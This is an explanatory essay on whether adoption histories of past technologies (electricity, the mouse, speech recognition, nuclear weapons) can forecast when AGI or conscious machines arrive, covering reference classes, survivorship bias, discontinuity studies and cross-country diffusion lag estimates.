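# Forecasting AGI and machine consciousness from the history of technology adoption

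## What is being forecast, and the argument from past adoption

People sometimes use the history of technology adoption to predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI) or conscious machines will arrive. They work out how many years technologies such as electricity, the computer mouse or the internet took to get from invention to everyday use, then apply a similar number of years to artificial intelligence. Forecasters call this an outside view. It bases a prediction on how often or how fast something happened (the base rate) in similar past cases (the reference class). An inside view uses details of the case itself, which for AI include computing power, training methods and test results.

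The outside view is attractive because forecasters can use it without knowing how AGI would work. They do have to decide what in the history of AI corresponds to the invention of the light bulb, and much of the trouble with the method comes from that decision.

### The argument in premises

Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. Past technologies took about L years to get from breakthrough to mass use.
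2. AI had its breakthrough in year T.
3. AI will take about as long as those technologies did.
4. So AGI, or conscious machines, will come around the year T + L.

Timothy B. Lee applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in a 2013 Washington Post article on the death of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the mouse (Drobnis, *Thirty years from prototype to product…the mouse*, 2013). According to the passage reprinted in Mother Jones' *Here's Why It Takes So Long* (2013), the mouse took from 1963 to the early 1990s to reach wide adoption, and the internet took from 1969, when its forerunner ARPANET started up, to about 2000. L is therefore roughly 30 years. T is 2005, when the first car able to drive itself over long distances appeared. Lee concluded that commercial self-driving cars would arrive sometime in the 2020s and become widespread in the 2030s.

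Lee took the thirty years from the computer scientist Bill Buxton. *The Long Nose of Innovation* (Buxton, 2008) relied on a 2003 report by Butler Lampson, a Microsoft colleague, which followed technologies such as local networks and relational databases from first inception to billion-dollar industry. Twenty years was typical, and thirty was not unusual. The forecaster Paul Saffo also has a 30-year rule, which he explains in the Shorenstein Center's *Paul Saffo, at The Institute For The Future*. He says that in the first decade out of the lab, a technology has no ready audience and its early products often fail. In the second decade it starts to take hold, but a number of products still fail. Lee and Buxton drew their cases from computing, so thirty years is at best a rule of thumb for that industry.

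### What the terms mean

A *breakthrough* is the dated event from which a forecaster starts counting. It can be an invention, a first working demonstration or a first public release, and the forecast depends heavily on which is chosen. For self-driving cars, Lee counted from 2005. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), the roboticist Rodney Brooks recalled a 1987 talk that showed a car driving itself on a freeway outside Munich. Brooks thinks the idea only began to look practical with the DARPA Urban Challenge, a contest for driverless cars in 2007. With L at 30, starting dates of 1987, 2005 and 2007 put mass use in 2017, 2035 and 2037. The 2017 forecast has already failed. Brooks reports that in 2026 the market leader, Waymo, has a license for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny fraction of the city's cars.

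*Adoption* means that people, firms or countries start using an existing technology. *Diffusion* is the spread of adoption through a population over time. It often follows an *S-curve*, in which few people adopt the technology at first, then many do within a short time, and growth levels off once nearly everyone who will adopt it has done so. In a talk summarized by Long Now (2008), Saffo warned that people expect change to follow a straight line instead of this curve, so they overestimate it in the short term and underestimate it in the long term.

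Mass use is a high point on the S-curve, but sources don't agree on which one. For the mouse, Lee puts it in the early 1990s, and Buxton puts it at the release of Windows 95. Economists also use the *adoption lag*, the estimated number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country. Arrival may mean only a handful of users, so an adoption lag doesn't measure the time to mass use. A count of users also doesn't measure the *intensity of use*, which is how much adopters use a technology.

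People often compare AI with *general-purpose technologies*, which are used across most of the economy and lead to further inventions. Electricity is the standard example.

*AGI* here means AI that does most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as people, nearly the same wording as in RAND Europe (2025). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, lists eight definitions. One requires a system to carry out most human professions as well as a typical human. A stricter one requires it to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Another scores AI against a well-educated adult across ten domains of cognition, with 27 percent for GPT-4 and 57 percent for GPT-5, two earlier OpenAI models. Others are based on whether AI can pursue complex goals independently,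 or automate AI research or science generally.

The list also includes "transformative AI", which requires a change in the world as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, so a forecast of it is partly a forecast of adoption. *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab* discusses a similar forecast, from a paper that gave "transformative AGI" less than a 1 percent chance by 2043. That paper's criterion was human-level robots, bodies included, available in mass quantities for less than $25 an hour. Someone who doubts this will happen by 2043 could consistently expect a single human-level system to be running in a laboratory many years earlier.

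*Machine consciousness* means subjective experience in an artificial system, so that there is something it is like to be that system. It is separate from AGI, because a machine could do most office work without experiencing anything, or have some dim experience and be useless at that work. People often conflate the two in conversation. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that many people who say "AGI" now mean either superhuman intelligence or something like whether the machine is conscious.

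### Three intervals inside one delay

The argument treats three intervals as a single period "from breakthrough to mass use": from an idea to a working system, from a working system to mass use, and from mass use to measurable change in the economy. Buxton counts the mouse's thirty years from a device that someone had already built, whereas Lampson counts his cases from first inception, which includes some of the research.

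Brooks thinks people make "outrageously wrong" predictions because they jump between time scales of this sort, and he distinguishes four. New research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations, and some take much longer. His example is the neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published the first computational model of a neuron in 1943, and a recognizably modern version came in 1960. Networks with many layers overtook other methods of labeling images in 2012, and large language models, which are neural networks trained on text, followed about a decade later. Once a technique works in the laboratory, Brooks adds, there is often a gold rush in which major improvements arrive every six months or so. Someone who starts paying attention at that point can easily mistake this pace for the pace of the whole process.

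The second of the four scales is hype, the growth of public attention. Brooks gives no length for it, and it is not a stage of development, but it can spoil a forecast because anyone who dates a breakthrough by the headlines will think the technology is newer than it is. In mid-2025 he saw no advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco's buses, but a year later nearly all the AI advertisements he saw on them were for agents.

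Deployment at scale comes next, and Brooks allows twenty years or more for software and longer for hardware. Bell Labs began developing the Unix operating system in 1969. Linux, a free version, dates from 1991, and Microsoft adopted it only in 2012, although software costs almost nothing to copy. Reshaping the economy takes longest, in his view more than fifty years of continuous deployment. When a reader suggested that the cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake. His figures are judgments based on long experience and illustrated with cases he chose himself, rather than measurements.

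Where Brooks gives durations, Sarma and colleagues mark points in time. *Capability existence* is the first time that an AI system with a given ability exists, probably inside the company that built it. *Operational deployment* is the point at which widely used products or workflows include that ability. *Societal transformation onset* is the point at which AI begins to have a measurable effect, at significant scale, on things such as productivity, labor markets or national security. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right. The two schemes fit together, and electricity in American factories supplies dates for each row:

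| Interval | Brooks's estimate | RAND stage that ends it | Electricity in American factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea to working system | 10–20 years, sometimes much longer | Capability existence | Michael Faraday discovers the principle of the generator in 1831; Thomas Edison is selling power by about 1882 |
| Working system to mass use | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Operational deployment | Motors drive the first factory machines around 1883; electricity supplies 80 percent of factory power by 1930 |
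| Mass use to economic change | More than 50 years of deployment | Societal transformation onset | Manufacturing productivity surges between 1919 and 1929 |

Factories adopted electric power slowly at first. According to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of mechanical drive power in American factories by 1900. Damron's *Gains from factory electrification* puts electricity's share of manufacturing power at 10 percent in that year and 80 percent in 1930. Adoption was slow partly because a steam-powered factory ran all its machines off one central shaft. Replacing the steam engine with one big electric motor brought little benefit, according to Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* (2024). The benefit came from giving each machine its own motor and then rearranging the building around the flow of work.

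The stage in the bottom row can begin before the one in the middle row is complete. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* reports that total factor productivity in manufacturing (output relative to the labor and capital that go into it) grew by less than 1 percent a year for over a quarter of a century, and then by an average of 6 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. The surge was under way while electricity was still spreading, roughly forty years after Edison's first sales, which is sooner than Brooks's fifty years.

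Sarma and colleagues put the gap between the first adoption of electricity and productivity gains across the whole sector at two to four decades. One study they cite for this seems to conflict with it. *Powering Up Productivity*, by Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), found that the gains from electricity were "rapid and long-lasting", and presented this as a departure from the established story. In Damron's data on individual manufacturers in North Carolina, those that electrified likewise raised their productivity and output relative to those that did not. The long delay and the rapid gains can both be true, because if factories gained soon after they electrified but most electrified late, productivity across the whole sector would still take decades to rise. On that reading, most of the delay came from the slow spread of the technology, and a forecaster who allows thirty years for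 adoption and then several more decades for economic effects is counting some of the same years twice.

Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that AI will keep to electricity's timetable, because software can reach users almost instantly over the internet and a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment. *Why I think AI take off is relatively slow* also argues that AI will probably spread faster than electricity, which arguably took up to forty years, but still more slowly than enthusiasts expect.

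### An adoption delay needs something to adopt

The central objection to the argument is that an adoption delay starts once a technology exists, while an AGI forecast is an estimate of when AGI will first exist. If the first AGI starts working in year A and reaches mass use L years later, adoption history may help to estimate A + L, the year of mass use. It doesn't help to estimate A, which is what most people want to know when they ask when AGI will arrive.

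This is hard to see in the numbered argument because its second premise and its conclusion are about different things. If T is 2012, when neural networks became the leading method for labeling images, and L is 30, then T + L is 2042. The premises support only the claim that neural networks of the 2012 kind will be in mass use by about 2042. To reach a conclusion about AGI, the forecaster has to add that AGI is the mature form of the technology that broke through in 2012, just as the mouse of 1995 was a mature form of the one from the 1960s.

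The history of the steam engine shows how that addition could turn out to be true or false. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical engine in 1712, to pump water out of mines. Someone watching it could have correctly predicted that engines would replace horses, but as Roots of Progress recounts, farmers were still plowing with horses two hundred years later. Some of what was missing in 1712 came from refining the same machine. James Watt and others made it more efficient and gave it smooth rotary motion, and engines then spread into factories. But steam engines never became light enough for most fields, and powered tractors took off only with a different invention, the internal combustion engine. No one could have predicted from the spread of steam power when that invention would come. A forecast of AGI therefore depends heavily on whether AGI will come from refining today's AI or will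 need a different invention, as the tractor did, and adoption data cannot settle which.

Roots of Progress itself draws a more careful conclusion from this history, that the transition to an economy built on AI will probably take decades. The objection does not apply to this conclusion, which is about spread and economic change. It is also reasonable to care about the date of wide impact, A + L, because people still have time to intervene until then, at least if nothing drastic can happen while AGI is confined to a few laboratories. But estimating A + L still requires an estimate of A.

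The objection is stronger for machine consciousness. One conscious machine in a laboratory would make "conscious machines exist" true, so the time to mass use is irrelevant. People also adopt machines for what they do, and a conscious system might do nothing that an unconscious one could not. And because there is no agreed test for consciousness, people might not be able to tell when the first conscious machine appeared.

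Defenders of the argument can reply in two ways. They can replace adoption delays with the time from idea to working system, looking for past inventions whose development might resemble AGI's. *Some examples of technology timelines* does this with speech recognition, the iPhone and nuclear bombs. Alternatively, they can argue that adoption itself drives capability, because users bring in the money, data and experience that developers need to build the next system.

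### Where AI stands in December 2026

The leading AI systems in December 2026 are built around large language models, which learn by predicting the next word of a text and can then attempt an open-ended range of tasks. OpenAI released one of them, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. Neither defined AGI or gave a test for it, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark where systems must work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard setup and 99.9 percent in one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

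Researchers disagree about whether AI systems already qualify as AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig declared in 2023 that AGI was here, arguing that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, a longtime AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the entire internet to learn. Ben Goertzel, a pioneer of the field, uses Astra and finds that it does only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark.

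If Brockman and Huang are right, year A has already come, and the objection about a missing invention no longer applies. With A at 2026 and L at 30, AGI would be in mass use around 2056, if thirty years is even roughly the right delay for software that people can reach over the internet. Anyone who agrees with Bach or Goertzel still has to estimate A by other means.

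## Choosing the past technologies to compare with AI

A forecaster can estimate A, the year in which AGI first exists, from how long earlier inventions took to get from idea to working system. The estimate then depends mostly on which inventions the forecaster chooses.

### What a reference class is for

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman illustrated the outside view with his own mistake. He and a small team of academics were designing a course on decision making for Israeli high schools, and he asked each of them how long it would take to prepare a proposal for the Ministry of Education. Their answers ranged from 18 to 30 months, as Green and Armstrong (2004) retell it in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*. These were inside views because everyone based them on the team's own plan. Kahneman then asked a colleague, Seymour, about other teams that had tried something similar. Kahneman recalled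 in McKinsey Quarterly that Seymour estimated 40 percent of them had failed and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team's own project took eight years.

The other teams were the reference class, and Seymour's two figures were base rates. Thinking harder about the plan would probably not have helped. *Inside outside view* describes an experiment in which students who visualized how, where and when they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. Students who only gave a date expected to finish four days before Christmas, but both groups finished three days before.

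Seymour's class worked well because the other teams had been doing almost the same job. Usually the choice is less obvious. An airliner belongs to the class of all aircraft, the class of its own model and the class of planes that its airline flies, and each class has a different crash rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that it affects all the main interpretations of probability, including the view that probabilities are personal degrees of belief, and not just the frequency interpretation, as people often assume. So forecasters can't avoid the problem by calling their number a judgment. *Multitudinous outside views* points out that people need some prior idea of what counts as similar before they can look for "similar" events, so even the first step relies partly on the inside view.

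### Five histories and the dates they give

Around 2020, the forecaster Nuño Sempere surveyed the timelines of a range of technologies to try to become slightly less confused about AGI. Five of those technologies show how much the choice of comparison matters.

| Technology | Some dates from Sempere's survey | AGI on the same path |
|---|---|---|
| Contact lenses | Glass lenses in 1888, plastic in 1939, lenses wearable for 16 hours a day in 1949, soft lenses in the 1970s and 1980s | Improves in public by small steps, and no one can name the year it became good |
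| Speech recognition | Spoken digits in 1952, 16 words in 1962, about 1,000 words in 1976, Apple's Siri in 2011 | Improves for decades while barely usable, then spreads quickly |
| Machine translation | A demonstration on 49 selected sentences in 1954, weather forecasts in 1977, neural networks in Google Translate in 2016 | Much the same, after an early false alarm: the 1954 team expected a solution within five years |
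| Flying cars | Prototypes since at least 1926 | Works in demonstrations but never reaches ordinary use |
| Nuclear weapons | Nuclear fission in 1938, the first bomb in 1945 | Appears suddenly, from a large secret project |

If the count starts in 2012, as in the earlier example, the seven years from fission to the bomb put AGI in 2019, but it did not arrive that year. Speech recognition, counted from 1952 to Siri, gives 2071, and machine translation gives 2074. Contact lenses give 2073 if the forecaster stops counting at 1949, or around 2100 if soft lenses are the first good ones. Flying cars give no date. Sempere drew no sweeping conclusion from the survey, and it does not seem to support one.

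The table also doesn't show that people were measuring different things. Sempere remarks that when speech recognition or translation went from 55 to 75 percent accuracy, people still joked about the errors. Going from 75 to 95 percent took these technologies from unusable to being everywhere. A researcher who followed the error rate would have seen steady progress, while users saw nothing and then a sudden arrival.

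### Technologies that never arrived

A list of past technologies with adoption dates has survivorship bias because it leaves out the ones that people never adopted. A forecaster can use the average delay from such a list to estimate how long adoption will take if a technology succeeds, but not whether it will succeed.

Sempere's count of nuclear programs shows how large the effect can be. Of 34 states that tried to obtain a bomb, 9 succeeded and 25 failed, a success rate of about 26 percent. The successful states took 14 years on average, with a standard deviation of 13. The unsuccessful ones spent an average of 20 years trying, excluding six whose history is uncertain.

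The nine successful attempts to build a bomb took 9 × 14 = 126 years of effort, and the 19 clear failures took another 19 × 20 = 380. That makes 506 years of effort for nine bombs, or one bomb every 56 years. If the chance of success were the same every year, it would be about 1.8 percent. Someone who looked only at the successes would predict a bomb after 14 years.

Neither figure carries over directly to AGI. Many of the states that failed didn't want a bomb very badly. Switzerland's effort consisted largely of committees and reports, and AI companies are trying much harder than that. Most of the 34 states also knew, after 1945, that a bomb was possible, an advantage the builders of a first AGI lack. The first AGI will come from the fastest program, so an average over all programs is the wrong statistic for A, even with the failures included.

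The remedy for survivorship bias is to count attempts instead of successes, and to record how long each failed attempt lasted. Unfinished attempts should be recorded as "not yet", with the number of years so far. For example, Sempere's survey listed text generation with solar sails and virtual reality as technologies that were making progress but were not mainstream, and gave GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, as the latest example of text generation. Within a few years, larger models of that kind were the basis of the leading AI systems, so it would have been wrong to record text generation as a failure in 2020.

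### Counting jumps instead of picking examples

Forecasters can support an early date for AGI by citing the atomic bomb, or a late one by citing machine translation. In its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), the research group AI Impacts tried to avoid such selective comparisons by counting how often technologies leap far ahead of their own past trends. If AI makes such a leap, a forecast based on typical rates of progress will give too late a date.

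The researchers measured each jump by how many years of progress it was ahead of the earlier trend. Suppose a quantity was growing by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. If it is now 800, it has gained 200 units, which is 100 years of progress at the old rate, in 5 years, so the jump is 95 years. They called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point fell well outside any plausible continuation.

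*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Twenty trends had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate, 15 had a large one, and 12, or 32 percent, had one that was both large and robust. Ten events accounted for all the large, robust jumps. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons then had around 4,500 times the power of TNT. The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ocean liners. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't set a transatlantic record until their range reached about 1,600 miles. Someone who followed range and speed separately might have seen that jump coming.

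Neither of the two AI trends in the study had a jump equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate. One trend was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in an image-labeling competition up to the 2012 result of AlexNet, a neural network, although AI Impacts had only two earlier years of results for comparison. An event can therefore be an obvious starting date for historians even if it was close to the earlier trend.

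AI Impacts treats the 32 percent as a loose upper bound on the base rate for technology in general, because its researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. To get a fairer sample, Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list for *A prior for technological discontinuities* and judged whether each had made a big jump. Twelve had, or 24 percent. Sempere guessed that a third of these would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would bring the figure down to 8 percent. A researcher from AI Impacts replied that eight of the 50 technologies were in both studies and that three of them had large, robust jumps, or about 42 percent leaving out a doubtful case. So the base rate could be anywhere from 8 to 42 percent, depending on how people choose the sample. For AI, Sempere settled on roughly 30 percent and admitted that this was not a principled calculation.

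How far a technology jumped ahead of its trend also depends on what is measured and what curve the trend is assumed to follow. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was more than two thousand years ahead of the trend in the speed of sending a 140-character message. But it took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, and Grace calculates that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The steamship Great Eastern, about five times as heavy as any ship before it, was some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, which fits the naval data better.

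AI Impacts found large jumps in 11 of 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. It found none in the six trends that came closer to measuring how well a product served its purpose. A definition of AGI based on the work it can do is more like the second kind of measure. This is a reason to expect smoother progress toward AGI, though six trends is a small sample.

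### Patterns in how inventions arrive

Rick Korzekwa, who worked on that study, later drew four patterns from the same research in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022). He found that the first version of a technology is almost always nearly useless, and that improvement then speeds up. He also found that less famous advances usually come shortly before the big one, and that experts disagree about what will work until someone makes it work. The first laser, for example, didn't make a spot bright enough to photograph for publication, and few of the researchers racing to build one had expected the winning design to succeed. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years before 1945, but about every six months for more than 15 years after the laser.

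If AI follows these patterns, the first system with some important new ability will work badly, and a much better one will follow soon afterward. Disagreement among researchers over whether AGI is feasible would also be little help in predicting its date, since Korzekwa expects them to disagree until it is demonstrated. Nuclear weapons are the clearest exception to the pattern of useless first versions. The Manhattan Project had to produce a working weapon secretly, quickly and from very scarce materials, so its scientists solved the practical problems before they tested anything. A government AI project with billions in funding might do the same.

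Korzekwa had not tested the patterns statistically, and thought there was about a 50 percent chance that at least one was mostly wrong. A commenter on the post objected that the sample came largely from the study of jumps, and that computers, guns and cell phones had developed without them. The commenter also suggested that AI might be more like big ships or buildings, because it will mostly be scaled-up versions of things that already exist. Korzekwa agreed that the objection about the sample was basically right, and added that there may never be a clear "first version" of an AI that changes the world.

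Another reader thought cherry-picking was unavoidable, because people can always choose the technology, time window and measurement that suit them. For example, the date of the first steam engine moves by millennia depending on whether one starts from Newcomen or from the steam-powered devices of antiquity. This reader preferred to look at the physics. In the early 20th century, measurements of atomic masses could have shown how powerful a nuclear weapon would be, and no trend in chemical explosives could. That is a good argument about the size of the change, but it doesn't help much with the date. A physicist in 1938 who knew exactly how much energy fission would release still had to guess how long a bomb would take to build, and might reasonably have looked at how long other big engineering projects had taken.

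### Reference class tennis

Honest forecasters with good data can still disagree about which class of cases AI belongs to. *Inside outside view* reports a dispute over this between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson argues that forecasters should look for a class of similar cases instead of trying to visualize what will happen. Yudkowsky replies that this leads to "reference class tennis", which *The Outside View isn’t magic* describes as one side insisting that some example belongs in the class and the other side denying it.

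Forecasters may choose very different reference classes for AI. *If AI is normal technology history is not reassuring* compares AI to technological revolutions such as agriculture and industrialization, then asks whether the right comparison might be the emergence of a new, smarter species. That comparison might help predict what happens to the existing species, but it is not much use for forecasting a date, because evolution has no inventors or investors.

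On this question, Kahneman deferred to Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford specialist in the method, in an interview excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Reference class forecasting* (2023). He guessed that Flyvbjerg would recommend choosing several classes and looking at the statistics for all of them. If they roughly agree, the forecast is probably about right, and if they don't, it needs more thought. Sempere's histories disagree widely, with dates from 2019 to about 2100, plus one "never", so anyone who reports only one of those dates is claiming more precision than the histories support.

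### The claim that AGI has no precedent

Some people refuse to compare AGI with any past technology because they think nothing like it has ever happened. The reader who preferred physics took roughly this view, and said the only lesson of history is not to draw lessons from it.

Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argue that decision makers strongly tend to treat their problems as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. Kahneman's own team did this when developing a high school course. The feeling that a case has no precedent is therefore weak evidence that it has none.

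The atomic bomb had no useful precedent as an explosive, and AI Impacts puts it about seven thousand years ahead of the trend, but governments had paid for large, urgent engineering projects before. Similarly, AGI's lack of precedent is a strong objection to forecasts of its effects on the world, but a weaker one to forecasts of how long people will take to solve the hard technical problem of building it. The objection to forecasts of timing gets stronger if AI does much of the research. Sempere notes that the estimated rates of jumps might hold only while humans do the research.

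### Structured analogies

People tend to find one analogy that supports their forecast and stop looking. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, proposed a procedure to prevent this. An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the situation, with a list of possible outcomes where feasible, and recruits experts, preferably at least five. Each expert lists as many similar past cases as possible, notes how they resemble the present one and how they differ, and rates the similarity from 0 to 10. The expert also matches each past case to the closest outcome on the list. The administrator then derives the forecast by a rule fixed beforehand, such as using the outcome of the highest-rated case.

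Green and Armstrong tested this on eight real conflicts, most of them disguised so that experts wouldn't recognize them. The conflicts included a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover bid for a telephone company and a standoff between two countries over a dam. Each had three to six possible outcomes.

| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 28% |
| Experts using unaided judgment | 32% |
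| Structured analogies | 46% |
| Structured analogies, from experts with two or more analogies and direct experience of the closest one | 60% |

The 60 percent figure comes from only 23 forecasts. Neither discussing the problem with colleagues nor long experience in conflict management improved accuracy. In the Green and Armstrong working paper, the experts also made their own predictions after listing their analogies, and were right 42 percent of the time, slightly less often than the rule. In the 22 cases where an expert's prediction contradicted that expert's own analogies, the expert was right only 25 percent of the time, while the rule, applied to the same analogies, was right 45 percent of the time.

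This is decent evidence that a fixed rule makes better use of analogies than people do, at least for conflicts. But eight conflicts are a small sample, and Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the methods at random. They also put experts who could think of no analogies in the unaided group. That could have biased the comparison in favor of the new method, but those experts did slightly better than the rest of the group.

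The results are much less useful for forecasting when AGI will arrive. The experts chose among a few ways that a dispute might end, and none of the options specified when. The most accurate experts had lived through something similar, but nobody has lived through anything similar to AGI. Everyone who rates how similar nuclear weapons are to AGI already knows that the weapons came quickly, so a wish for an early or late date can influence the rating.

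The closest evidence on timing is a 1994 experiment by Buehler, Griffin and Ross, the only relevant earlier study that Green and Armstrong found. In it, 123 people predicted how long they would take to finish a computer assignment. Those who first recalled similar tasks were less optimistic than the others and about twice as likely to finish by the time they had predicted. Recalling past cases can therefore improve a forecast of duration, but the experiment covered only one assignment, and the participants were recalling their own work.

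### Views of history behind the choice

A rule can combine analogies, but people still have to decide what AI resembles. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disagreements of this kind explain the debate about AGI better than disagreements about the technology do. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who believe that continued AI development will profoundly change society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. The two camps disagree about whether non-biological intelligence is possible and whether people could recognize it, how long a stretch of history a forecaster should use, and whether technological growth will be exponential, steady or stagnant. Fisher and Severini think that science cannot prove an answer to any of these questions.

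Their second question is which past developments to compare with AI. The inventor Ray Kurzweil traces accelerating growth back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang, and on that basis expects human and artificial intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s. The economist Daron Acemoglu limited his analysis of AI's effects to the next ten years. People can disagree on the third question even when they use the same facts. Theodore Modis supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's 2005 book, but he sees the middle of an S-curve where Kurzweil sees an exponential curve. S-curve forecasts can also be wrong. Modis once fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72 percent of people, but Fisher and Severini put current use in the United States at about 92 percent.

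The thesis fits Kurzweil and Modis well. It fits AGI less well when AGI is defined by the work a system can do, because people can check whether a system does a job as well as a person, whatever they believe about the Big Bang. Fisher and Severini also base their case on reading prominent writers, and did not measure how much of the spread in AGI forecasts comes from views of history and how much from technical judgments.

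### A checklist for choosing cases

Nobody can prove that a reference class is the right one, but forecasters can at least avoid choosing it for the date it gives. They should do the following before any arithmetic:

1. Define the event and the interval. "First system that does most economically valuable cognitive work, counted from the first working demonstration of the method" is specific enough. "AGI, counted from the breakthrough" is not.
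2. Write down what qualifies a case for the class, and which events start and end its clock. For speech recognition, decide between 1952 and 1990, when a dictation product came out, before working out what each would imply.
3. Take the cases from a list that someone else made for another purpose, or ask several experts to draw up lists separately.
4. Include failed and unfinished attempts, with the number of years that people have spent on each.
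5. Rate each case for similarity to AI, with reasons for and against. If possible, give this job to people who haven't seen the delays.
6. Fix the rule that will turn the cases into a forecast, including what happens to cases without an end date.
7. Repeat the exercise with at least two other classes, one of them chosen by somebody who expects to disagree with the result, and publish every date that comes out.
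8. Keep later adjustments separate. If AI seems likely to move faster than the class because of computing power or investment, show the date before and after the change, so that readers can see how much of the forecast comes from history.

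## Measuring how long past technologies took to spread

After choosing past cases, a forecaster needs to know how long each technology took to spread. The newest large dataset is in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency that deals with patents. The paper estimates adoption lags in 139 countries for 31 technologies, from spinning spindles (1779) to 4G mobile networks (2009). The average lag was 41 years. The last column of this table leaves out the fastest and slowest tenth of countries.

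| Technology | Year the count starts | Average lag in years | Range across most countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 19 to 71 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 12 to 66 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 39 to 65 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 11 to 17 |
| Electric vehicles | 1973 | 37 | 36 to 38 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 1 to 9 |
| 4G | 2009 | 2 | −1 to 4 |

Newer technologies mostly have shorter lags, but solar power took longer than cars to reach the average country, and electric vehicles took almost as long. This is partly because the lags are measured from different kinds of events. Fink and colleagues count solar power from 1954, when Bell Labs made a silicon solar cell, so its 56-year lag includes decades of research and cost-cutting. They count electric vehicles from a 1973 General Motors prototype. They count 4G from its commercial launch in Norway, so the two-year lag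 for 4G leaves out the time engineers spent developing it.

### How the shape of a curve gives a date

Fink and colleagues don't look up the year in which each technology arrived in each country. They infer it from the way that use grew afterward. In simplified form, their equation is:

log of use in year t = a + b × t + c × ln(t − τ − D)

Here τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag, so t − τ − D is the number of years since the technology arrived. The number *a* depends on how heavily a country uses the technology and shifts the whole curve up or down. The number *b* is a steady growth rate that all countries share. The last term makes the curve bend, because a logarithm rises steeply at first and then flattens. The full model also adjusts for national income and for conditions that affect many technologies at once.

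The arrival date is estimated from the bend in the curve. If c is 1, the last term adds about 10 percent a year to growth in the tenth year after arrival, but only 2 percent in the fiftieth. Suppose a technology dates from 1880 and that in 1930, after subtracting the steady growth, its use is rising by 2 percent a year in one country and 10 percent in another. The first country has had it for about fifty years and the second for about ten, so their lags are 0 and 40 years. The lags would be the same even if the second country used the technology more, because the level of use affects only *a*.

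The method comes from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), which found an average lag of 45 years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, for 15 technologies in 166 countries. A draft of the paper (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) estimates when steamships and motor ships arrived in each country from the shape of its adoption curve. The curve for the United States was already fairly flat when the data began, which implied that the ships had arrived in 1813. Argentina's curve was steeper and Japan's was steeper still, and their estimated dates were 1868 and 1901. The estimate for Nigeria was 1959. Counting from the first American steamboat patent in 1788, the lags are 25 years for the United States, 80 for Argentina, 113 for Japan and 171 for Nigeria.

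That draft had an average of 47 years and a median of 35. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the work to 25 technologies and got an average of 42. These economists used versions of the same model and much of the same data, so their results, which range from 41 to 47 years, are not independent confirmations. Their agreement mainly shows that the result holds when more technologies are added.

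### How far to trust the lags

Only 1,275 of the 2,233 WIPO estimates (57 percent), each for one technology in one country, passed a quality test. Fink and colleagues rejected an estimate if it was statistically imprecise or implied that the country had adopted the technology more than ten years before its invention. For personal computers, 63 of 64 estimates passed, but only 49 of 139 passed for telephones and 23 of 110 for 2G mobile networks.

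About a third of Comin and Hobijn's estimates also failed, which they traced to three causes. Some countries' data are too noisy to show a bend. In others, including some African countries that went through decolonization or civil war, use grew faster over time, whereas in the model its growth slows. And some records begin so long after a technology arrived that the curve is already nearly flat. The excluded countries are therefore not a random sample, and it is hard to tell whether excluding them makes the average too high or too low.

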